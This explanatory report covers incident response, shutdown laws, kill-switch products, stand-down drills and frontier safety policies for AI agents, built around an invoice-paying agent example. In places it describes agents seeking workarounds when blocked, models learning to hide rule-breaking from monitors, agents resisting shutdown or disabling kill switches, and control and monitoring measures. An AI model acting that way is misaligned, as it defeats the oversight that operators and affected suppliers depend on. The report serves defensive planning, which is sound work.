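The only recovery practice is to verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume. The operator rebuilds from known-good versions of the model, harness and tool settings, and checks that monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown controls work. It should also test whether the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. Finally, it records who decided to restart and what risk remains.

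A replay is a good minimum test, but it repeats only the steps the agent took last time. If the manufacturer blocks changes to suppliers' bank details, the agent may look for another way to complete a failed payment, such as using a different supplier record. Testers should give the agent the same impossible task again and observe what it tries.

The agencies add a concern specific to AI, which they call training-safe recovery. If an incident occurs during training, the recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to it nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions breaking a rule, the model may learn to break the rule without mentioning it. Deployers face a milder form of this problem with agents that keep notes. If the invoice agent records which payments set off an alarm, it may learn to avoid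 the alarm and continue making bad payments.

### Reporting

The last three practices cover affected parties, government and the public. Operators should start on them while an incident is still under way.

Organisations should notify everyone whose systems their agent compromised or exploited, including those it only passed through on the way to another target. They should also give those victims' incident responders timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the model developers, evaluators and infrastructure suppliers involved. If a manufacturer's invoice agent sent one supplier's bank details to another, the manufacturer would tell both suppliers and the model's provider.

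Operators have to meet any legal reporting duties, such as those for cybersecurity incidents. Beyond that, the agencies invite voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and a similar centre at the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because an ordinary breach report may cover only which system was affected. Operators should also inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

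A company has little to gain from voluntarily reporting a near-miss, though other companies might learn a lot from it. Green's legal advice suggests that reporting could also create legal risk. She notes that the agencies don't mention legal privilege, which can keep an internal investigation's findings out of court, and she expects their definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. Storing transcripts may also conflict with privacy rules, since the invoice agent's records contain suppliers' names and account numbers. She recommends resolving such conflicts before an incident.

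Green also predicts that the voluntary practices will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. A deployer that ignored all ten might then struggle to defend itself, even though the agencies wrote them mainly for developers. No court appears to have tested this yet.

### Criticisms of the October practices

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* makes the most detailed criticisms. Its author co-founded Mitiga, which investigates attacks on cloud systems and so has a commercial interest in wider monitoring. The article welcomes the practices as the first joint government attempt to apply incident response to this kind of failure, but argues that they leave large gaps for everyone except the developers.

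One gap is the exclusion of injected instructions, because the people responding to an incident often can't tell whether an injection caused it. If the invoice agent pays an unlisted supplier, the cause could be hidden text in any of several hundred invoices or a shortcut that the agent found by itself. Anthropic was still revising its explanation of its own incidents weeks after disclosing them. The distinction is useful in a final report because the manufacturer needs to find the malicious invoice and block others like it after an injection, but examine the agent's task, permissions and model after an uninstructed action.

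Injected actions fall under the exclusion, but they are cybersecurity incidents, and companies have established procedures for those. If the manufacturer writes two procedures, it could lose an hour choosing between them. One procedure should cover both kinds of incident and begin with suspending the agent, preserving the evidence and cancelling pending payments. Investigators can classify the event later.

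TechRadar also objects that the four monitoring layers leave out identity, including access tokens, the digital passes that let software into an account without a password. A deployed agent acts largely through these tokens, and the systems it enters, not the agent, record their use. If Microsoft or another vendor hosts the agent, the customer may see little of the model, harness or host, but it can still see which of its own accounts the agent used and when.

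The agencies do advise revoking compromised credentials, and ExecutiveGov mentions that they refer readers to a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. The six-agency guidance goes further and recommends that companies log and audit changes in identity and privileges. Deployers can find the missing advice only by reading the spring and October publications together.

The criticism that matters most in practice is that affected third parties get little guidance. The author estimates that about half of the incidents developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. These victims did not train, test or deploy the agents that entered their systems. The practices call for developers to notify victims but don't cover what victims should do next.

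TechRadar suggests several steps for victims. A victim should treat and report the event as an intrusion. It should revoke the tokens in its own systems because, under the practices, the developer is expected to revoke only the credentials it controls. It should also search for anything the agent left behind, such as newly authorised applications, published software or notes for other agents. And it needs to have kept its logs for longer than the typical 90 days, or the evidence may be gone before the developer's warning arrives.

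None of the three agencies appears to have responded to the article directly. The October practices include a channel through which a victim could warn the developer, and the NCSC's advice on traceable agents would help the victim find out whom to warn. Neither measure helps a small company with no one who can interpret the transcripts it receives.

### NIST's planned revisions

NIST lists some of these gaps as future work. Its report on the May workshop, Internal Report 8621, summarises discussions among more than 400 participants and sets out next steps. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, the general guide to cybersecurity incidents on which the October practices are based. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that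 may cause harm.

Injected instructions would presumably fall under Part A and an agent's own shortcuts under Part B, so the revision could fill the gap in coverage but still leave responders to classify an incident before they can act. A shared set of first steps before the two parts would avoid this problem.

The workshop's findings also complicate the six agencies' advice to manage agents within existing cyber security frameworks. NIST's report warns that incident procedures written for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* gives several reasons. Disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent that has access to many services. An AI system may behave differently when investigators try to reproduce an incident, and conventional monitoring may miss a planted instruction or a change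 in the model's behaviour. These problems support extending the existing frameworks, as NIST proposes, rather than replacing them.

Participants recommended containing an agent by withdrawing its authorisations instead of isolating a machine. They also wanted stronger management of the accounts agents use, similar to TechRadar's recommendation. Contracts with AI suppliers should specify who reports an incident and what each party is responsible for. The contract for the invoice agent could also list which of the provider's records the manufacturer would receive.

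NIST also plans to examine how its guidance on logs should change for AI, set up a community where organisations can share lessons, and convene a group of agent developers and evaluators focused on monitoring and containment. Guidance specifically for deployers is less certain. TechRadar writes that NIST plans to work on agentic systems in later phases, while ExecutiveGov reports only that future phases may address the training and evaluation of these systems.

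Participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. The planned community may therefore hold tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. The manufacturer could hold one in an afternoon with the treasurer, the night shift and someone from IT, beginning with the 2 a.m. payment to the unlisted supplier.

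## Shutdown laws, shutdown products and shutdown drills

A tabletop exercise may reveal that nobody on the night shift knows who is allowed to stop the company's invoice agent. A company can decide this for its own agents in an afternoon, but deciding who should be allowed to stop a model that thousands of companies use is harder. In 2026, several members of the US Congress proposed giving the federal government that power.

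### Who can order a stop, and how far it reaches

Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent starts paying suppliers twice. Several people could stop it, but some of them would stop much else besides.

| What stops | Who could order it | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The person on call, or a monitor with permission | Colleagues and agents waiting for its output |
| All of one company's agents | A named executive or deputy | Departments whose agents did nothing wrong |
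| One customer's access to a model | The provider | Everything the customer has built on that model |
| A model for all customers | The provider, alone or under a government order | Companies that had no part in the incident |

The order should normally be the one nearest the top of the table that the evidence allows. Suspending one agent is enough if a faulty setting caused the duplicate payments, but if the fault is in a connector that ten other agents use, they have to stop too.

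IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of who shuts down AI in a purchased product, the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. Both should be able to, because either may notice a problem first. But the customer should decide when its own agent restarts. If Microsoft repaired a fault in Payables Agent and switched it back on for every customer, the agent might draft entries for invoices that clerks had already booked by hand.

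### The American bills

Three bills deal directly with stopping AI systems, and a fourth, the FRONTIER Act, includes a similar power in a wider plan for oversight. None had become law by late November 2026.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who could stop what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | The homeland security secretary could order a developer to slow or stop a model | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November |
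| Stop Rogue AI Act | Reps. Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | Organisations could cut off agents on their own networks, using national standards | Introduced in the House in September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Sen. John Kennedy and Rep. Tom Kean Jr. (both Republicans) | Developers could stop their own models | Another senator blocked a fast-track vote on 16 September; Kean introduced a House bill on 24 September |
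| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development | Introduced in July; Trahan outlined changes on 19 November |

Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The act would cover a system if the computing used to train it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, such a company would have to be able to refuse new requests, restrict or end users' access, block suspicious accounts, reduce the system's computing power, disable single capabilities, and shut the model down completely.

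The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Possible triggers include a system causing ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct, sabotaging a shutdown instruction, or hiding its actions from monitors. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by reducing a model's computing power.

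The company would carry out the order itself, as the government would have no switch of its own. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, and notify affected users where possible. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the restrictions would stay in force meanwhile. The fine for defying an emergency order could be up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, 25 days of fines at that rate would equal a year's revenue from the system, but they would be a smaller share of a much larger developer's revenue.

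It is doubtful that the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) claims in its press release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The testing exclusion would probably also apply to the breaches during Irregular's tests.

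The triggers are also far too high to protect a single deployer. The manufacturer could lose its whole cash reserve without approaching $100 million in damage, so it would still need its own way to stop the agent.

The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses that need more directly. Sabin (2026) reported the bill on 3 September in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, though ITPro dates its formal introduction to 15 September. It would direct NIST to develop standards for discovering, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, the bill's sponsors are concerned about agents that employees activate or outside vendors bring in without the organisation's knowledge. The agent that the manufacturer's clerk installed on her laptop is an example.

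Gottheimer says the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". The comparison overstates the bill, since a driving licence is compulsory and the sponsors describe work for NIST, not a duty for companies to follow the results. Still, with a common standard, the manufacturer could require its suppliers to meet it.

The AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the developer decide when to use it. Senator Kennedy tried to speed up his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked the bill because he feared that an open-ended mandate would reach ordinary uses of AI. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch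 into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul instead proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay.

The thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act meet part of Paul's objection, because a small firm's prescription software would not be a covered system and would not need its own shutdown switch. However, if that software runs on a covered model, it would stop working for the doctor when the model was shut down.

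The bills' prospects are uncertain. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends, and in January he will become the fourth-ranking House Democrat. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) predicts a new opportunity for Democrats when they take control of Congress, but notes that President Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan agreement but says divided government makes the scope and timing of any law hard to predict.

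### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act includes duties on stopping "high-risk" AI systems, although these duties do not yet apply. High-risk systems include AI used for certain sensitive purposes and AI in products such as medical devices. The manufacturer's agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants would be, because the Act lists recruitment among the sensitive uses.

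Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider has to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
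- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last requirement involves more than cutting off a model's output. If the recruitment agent stops halfway through sending rejections, only some applicants will have heard, and the list may not show which. In a safe state, a person could take over without writing to anyone twice.

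Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system's operation. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

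This requires much less evidence than the American bill does. A personnel manager who notices that the agent rejects nearly every applicant over 50 would have reason to suspend it, without waiting for anyone to prove discrimination or calculate the damage.

The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Anthropic took longer than this six-month minimum to discover one of its breaches.

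An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The recruitment agent could run for another year before the law requires anyone to be able to stop it. The manufacturer has little reason to wait, since a stop button and a trained manager are useful even without a legal duty.

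### Shutdown products and what they leave running

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells an AI Kill Switch that cuts off agents' access to models at connected gateways. OpenAI's Control Room does much the same at its inference engines. CrowdStrike's product suits a company that already sends its agents' model requests through a gateway. It does not affect agents that reach a model by another route or run a small model on their own computer.

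Nvidia launched Sentry on 28 September. IT Brew describes it as hardware-level protection that aims to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries. An agent should find a hardware control harder to tamper with than a program running beside it. But Sentry can only quarantine agents on equipment that has it, and the manufacturer may not know what equipment its software vendors use.

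A business using either product still needs to control credentials, which determine what an agent or its leftover programs can still do. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises dividing agents into small groups, each with identities that a business can revoke through its existing cloud controls. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". If the invoice agent's bank credential expires after 15 minutes and the renewal system refuses to issue another, the agent can do only limited harm when a stop order fails to reach it.

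| Method | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting model access at a gateway | The agent's next decision | Programs it has started; agents with another route to a model |
| Quarantine at the hardware level | The agent's activity on that machine | Work it has passed to other machines |
| Revoking credentials | New access to the ledger, mailbox or bank | Sessions already open at some services; instructions already accepted |
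| Expiring credentials | Access that nobody remembered to revoke | Everything until the expiry time |

For an agent that handles money, a company should both cut model access and revoke credentials.

IT Brew also warns that an agent able to escape its boundaries might disable the switch. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by blocking its agents' access to the list of stopped agents and to the accounts that control it. It also has to check that the stop works, since a control panel may display "stopped" only because the order was sent.

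### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a stand-down drill in which the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has ceased all activity and lost access to every system. The article argues that no agent should have access to an organisation's systems until it has passed the drill, and that agents must be tested while working together because testing them one at a time can miss what they do as a group. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part after exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

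The article refers to being sure that agents "will obey an order to stop", but also notes that a convincing instruction achieves little if the agent can keep using its tools. The drill should therefore test the controls outside the agent, even if the agent replies that it has stopped.

At the manufacturer, a drill might use the invoice agent, the agent that adds suppliers and the delivery-scheduling agent, all connected to copies of the company's systems and a simulated bank:

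1. The three agents work normally for an hour, passing tasks to one another, so that some work is always unfinished.
2. Without warning, the tester reports a serious problem to the person on call, who has to order the stop. The clock starts with the report.
3. From a separate machine, the tester tries each agent's credentials. The ledger, mailbox and simulated bank should all refuse them.
4. The tester reads the records kept by those systems and by the network, and looks for any action after the order.
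5. The tester searches for work that could start later, such as scheduled jobs, queued payments, and messages that another agent would act on.
6. The systems stay under observation overnight. A drill that ended at five in the afternoon would miss a job scheduled for two in the morning.
7. Clerks work out which tasks are unfinished, and someone with authority decides on the restart.

The fifth step is easy to neglect. Suppose the invoice agent has asked the supplier agent to correct some bank details. If the drill stops only the invoice agent, the supplier agent may still make the change and then ask another agent to release the payment.

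A shutdown drill can succeed without stopping a payment the agent has already sent. Suppose the invoice agent sends the bank a €4,200 payment at 14:00:00, and the stop order takes effect 20 seconds later. Every credential no longer works and no program is running, so the drill counts as a success. If the bank processes payments in a batch at 16:00, the money will still leave the account unless someone calls the bank before then. If the payment was instant, the supplier already has the money, and the company can only ask for it back. The person who orders a stop therefore needs a list of recent and pending payments and the bank's emergency number.

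Few companies seem to have tested any of this. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Some of the 79% may also have a switch that works, but without a test they would only find out during an incident.

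### When a broad stop does more harm than the incident

The most common objection to kill switches is that AI is now part of so much ordinary work that stopping it could cause more damage than it prevents. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that workflows could fail overnight if a model became unavailable, and that a switch could cause economic harm if someone triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards. Others doubt that a complete stop is possible. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, says AI is on phones, laptops and networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it" first.

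Wilson's doubt applies best to a universal switch, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not propose. A developer can stop a model that runs on its own servers but not copies that other people have downloaded and run themselves, so the Act would leave those copies running. That gap doesn't justify leaving hosted models without a switch.

Barlet's objection is harder to answer. Suppose 10,000 companies use a model, and each loses €2,000 a day while its agents are idle. Stopping the model for everyone for one day costs €20 million. If the model is causing losses of €50,000 a day at each of ten companies, that stop prevents €500,000 of damage, one-fortieth of what it costs. In that case, the ten companies should suspend their own agents instead.

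The answer changes if the fault might spread and cause the same loss at all 10,000 companies on the same day. The possible damage is then €500 million, and a one-day stop is worthwhile if the chance of this is above 4%. These figures leave out harm that is hard to value in money, such as a hospital losing a system that its staff depend on. But they show why responders need to find out quickly whether customers share the fault.

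The deletion at PocketOS did not justify stopping Claude for everyone, because it depended on a credential with excessive permissions, which PocketOS could revoke. But if someone had secretly altered the model to misbehave on a signal, every customer would be exposed, and their own settings might not protect them. A provider would then have good reason to withdraw the model before the first large loss.

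The graduated orders in the AI Kill Switch Act are a sensible but imperfect response to the objection. Halving a model's computing power may halve the rate at which damage such as duplicate payments accumulates, but it does little to prevent a single disclosure of every supplier's bank details. For that kind of danger, disabling one capability, such as sending data to outside addresses, would be narrower and more effective.

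### Working without a model

A company that cannot work without its agents will hesitate to stop them. Suppose the finance manager gets an alert about the agents the day before wages are due. If only the agents can prepare the payments, she has a strong reason to hope the alert is false. Having another way to prepare them lets her order a stop on weaker evidence, so a fallback improves safety as well as keeping the business running.

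In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, through no choice of their own. On 12 June the US Commerce Department introduced export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* explains that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

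The order covered only some users, but Anthropic had no way to apply it to them alone. A deployer can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If all of the manufacturer's agents share one account, blocking the invoice agent blocks the others too.

The customers also could not know how long the suspension would last. In August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable oversight" of new models and its opaque standards for judging their risks (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). The senators are political opponents of the administration, but a company planning for continuity has the same complaint, because it cannot know in advance which model the government might restrict or for how long.

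Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent had depended on Fable 5 and handled 100 invoices each working day. The suspension began on a Friday and covered the next 12 working days, in which 1,200 invoices would have arrived. If clerks could process 40 a day by hand, they would have finished 480 and left 720 waiting. Once access was restored, an agent that could handle 150 a day would have needed more than 14 working days to clear the backlog while keeping up with new invoices.

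The manufacturer could reduce the harm by deciding beforehand that clerks will first handle invoices from small suppliers, invoices with early-payment discounts and invoices for materials the factory is about to run out of. The others could wait until close to their due dates. Clerks need to practise this, perhaps one day a month, using the ledger without the agent's suggestions. They also need their own working logins, which the company may have cancelled when the agent took over.

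Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, quoted in ITPro, recommends starting with an inventory of where critical processes use AI models, which providers they rely on, and what data and systems they connect to. The inventory should include purchased software, because the manufacturer might discover that its accounting package and its delivery planner use the same model. Guccione expects smaller companies to be at greater risk, since they have less money to spread across several models.

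Barlet advises avoiding dependence on a single provider where possible. The June case supports this, because a company that had chosen Mythos 5 as its fallback for Fable 5 would have lost both at once. An older model from the same provider would have been available if the restriction named only the newest ones, but a dispute over the whole provider could remove that too. The fallback should come from another developer and ideally run in another company's data centres. If a widely used model disappears, many other customers will also try to switch, so the contract for the fallback should reserve some capacity.

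A second model can also weaken safeguards that the company tuned to the first. It may misread different invoices, respond differently to a planted instruction, or ask for approval less often. The manufacturer should test it every few months on old invoices, including ones that once deceived the main agent, and run a stand-down drill with it. When it first takes over, it could draft payments for clerks to approve, with no access to the bank. Payments to suppliers would be slower for a few days, but the company would avoid giving payment rights to an unfamiliar model during an emergency.

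## Proposals that tie safeguards to capability thresholds

AI developers try to choose safeguards for their most capable models before they know how those models will behave, as a company does when it keeps an untested fallback model away from the bank. They describe a dangerous level of ability, called a capability threshold, choose tests for it, and name the safeguards required when a model reaches it. Safeguards are easier to agree on before a finished product is waiting to go on sale.

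### How developers fix safeguards in advance

Twelve developers had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The most common subjects were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds.

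OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds for each. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model at the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at the Critical threshold could open unprecedented new ones. Models at either threshold need safeguards before release, and those at Critical also need them during development, because a model could do harm or someone could steal it before it is released.

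Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind works out how a model could lead to severe harm and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities this would take. It runs early-warning tests designed to trigger an alert before a model is likely to reach that level, and an alert leads to a response plan. If the model reaches the level, DeepMind prepares a safety case, and an internal body must accept the remaining risk before general release.

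Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Developer | Example of a threshold | How it tests | What falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
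| OpenAI | A model could open new routes to severe harm through cyberattacks | Capability tests and expert judgement | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Google DeepMind | A model helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Early-warning tests, with an earlier alert | Stronger security, a safety case and internal approval |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost | Capability tests and evidence on the pace of AI progress | Central logs of critical development work, examined by AI, and a risk report with outside review |

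Anthropic would also consider its research threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. It defines doubling as two years' progress in one. For example, if models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing each year, doubled progress would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). In October, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but its figure was for well-defined tasks, while the threshold covers AI capabilities as a whole.

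Thresholds like this are hard to apply. Anthropic reworded this one in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective assessments than it liked. Google DeepMind may choose specific safeguards only once a model reaches a capability level, because it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate.

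Both companies also take their competitors into account. When DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider whether another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, in which case releasing its own adds less danger. That is a reasonable way to think about the world's total risk, but to a customer, "acceptable" may then mean little more dangerous than models already on sale. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

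### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

After several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities under its framework in Astra, an unreleased model. It disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber capabilities.

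The threshold affected how OpenAI trained its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the preliminary evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face breach as reasons for strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. The training pauses that summer were part of the same effort.

However, safeguards for a Critical model are supposed to be in place during development, and they may not have been ready when the tests found a model that might already have crossed the threshold. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the framework did not yet specify the responses to Critical capability when it came out in 2025. A threshold is far more useful if the developer has built the safeguards before a model comes close to it, which is the purpose of DeepMind's earlier alert.

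The Critical rating matters to a company that runs an invoice agent on Astra, even though the company doesn't intend to use the agent for cyberattacks. A model skilled at attacking systems is also skilled at finding leftover permissions, so the rating is a good reason to search for them before switching models.

### Anthropic loosens its pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described the pledge in late 2025 as a commitment to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

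Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with narrower commitments. Anthropic now promises to delay development and release in two situations, both of which involve models that cross its automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
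- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this argument. Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither covers what may be the most likely case, where several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

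The argument has some force, but any developer could use it, and if they all did, nobody would stop. Anthropic answers that governments or independent bodies should hold every developer to the same standard. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow, and that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the change and how other developers react.

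Anthropic can still pause when it chooses, and it halted its cyber evaluations and some training in the summer. But a customer can plan around a commitment more easily than around a provider's discretion. If the manufacturer depends on a safeguard, such as a classifier that blocks certain actions, it should name that safeguard in the contract and require notice before the provider removes it. A reference to the provider's safety policy gives less protection, because the provider can rewrite the policy during the contract. These policies also address catastrophes such as pandemics, so a model could make a serious business error, such as paying every supplier twice, without coming near any of their thresholds.

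### DeepMind's approach to AGI safety

Thresholds determine when stronger safeguards are due. Shah and colleagues are more concerned with what the safeguards should be. They sort the dangers into four areas according to what drives them. Their subject is harm severe enough to affect humanity, but the same distinctions apply to an invoice agent:

| Area | What happens | A small example |
|---|---|---|
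| Misuse | A user tells the AI system to do harm | A clerk has the agent pay a friend's invented invoice |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly does something its developer did not intend | The agent edits a supplier's bank details although it has read that only clerks may do so |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | The agent reads €420 as €4,200 |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from many parties acting together, with no single one at fault | Forty companies' agents all pay on the last permitted day, and a small supplier runs out of cash |

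The DeepMind paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should handle them, and structural risks because they often need new norms or institutions. A deployer will probably have different priorities, since mistakes may well be its most frequent problem. The paper mentions four remedies for mistakes: more capable systems, keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, separate checks that an action is safe, and deployment in stages. The manufacturer can apply the last three itself.

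DeepMind proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. First, developers try to train the model not to pursue goals they did not intend. Second, they put safeguards around the model that have to work even if the training failed. These safeguards treat the AI system as an untrusted insider and rely on access control and monitoring. Shah and colleagues expect monitoring in particular to benefit as AI improves, because better models can also be better monitors.

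A deployer can build only the second line, the limits around the model. It has to take the first largely on trust, which is a good reason not to weaken those limits because a provider offers reassurances about the model.

Shah and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of safety case against misuse. The first is that the system is unable to cause the harm, and the second is that testers have attacked the safeguards and found them strong enough. An inability argument no longer holds once a more capable model arrives. Many deployers rely on an unwritten inability argument when they assume that their agent will not find configuration mistakes.

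The approach assumes that AI capabilities do not make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If this holds, developers can test their safeguards and correct faulty assumptions as models improve. Customers see less of this gradual progress because they receive only released versions. A company that skips three releases and installs the fourth could face a large jump even if the developer saw only gradual improvement.

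### Reporting triggers inside an organisation

A threshold achieves little if the people who see it crossed do not tell the people who can act. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, works through this problem for a hypothetical project in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. She takes no position on whether that would be wise. Her technical teams would have to report to the leadership on three occasions:

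- at regular intervals, such as every quarter
- whenever effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency, has grown by a set amount
- whenever a model shows a capability on a list drawn up in advance.

The three triggers cover one another's gaps. A quarterly report might come too late after a sudden advance, and a list omits whatever its writers failed to imagine. The size of the growth step affects how many reports are required. Hastings-Woodhouse cites twofold, fourfold and sixfold steps from developers' earlier policies. If effective compute grew 64-fold, these would produce six, three and two reports respectively.

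The manufacturer, which does not train models, could use the value of the payments its agent handles in the same way. It could require a report to the treasurer every quarter, whenever the monthly total doubles, and whenever the agent takes an action on a written list, such as trying to open a system outside its task.

Hastings-Woodhouse would set the threshold for reporting a capability well below the threshold for pausing development. This makes it easier for someone to report early, because the report does not stop anyone's work. For the invoice agent, a single refused attempt to edit bank details could require a report, while a successful one would require suspending the agent at once.

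Reports would go to the project's leadership, its internal auditors and a separate team that monitors risk. Reports of a dangerous capability that appeared without warning would go through an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

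Technical staff would also have a channel for dissent. A representative would protect their anonymity, and the project would have to resolve each concern as well as record it. A company might need this channel more than the emergency one. For example, a clerk who thinks the invoice agent is unsafe may have a manager whose bonus depends on the savings it brings. She needs a way to take her concern to the treasurer or the auditors, and a deadline for a reply.

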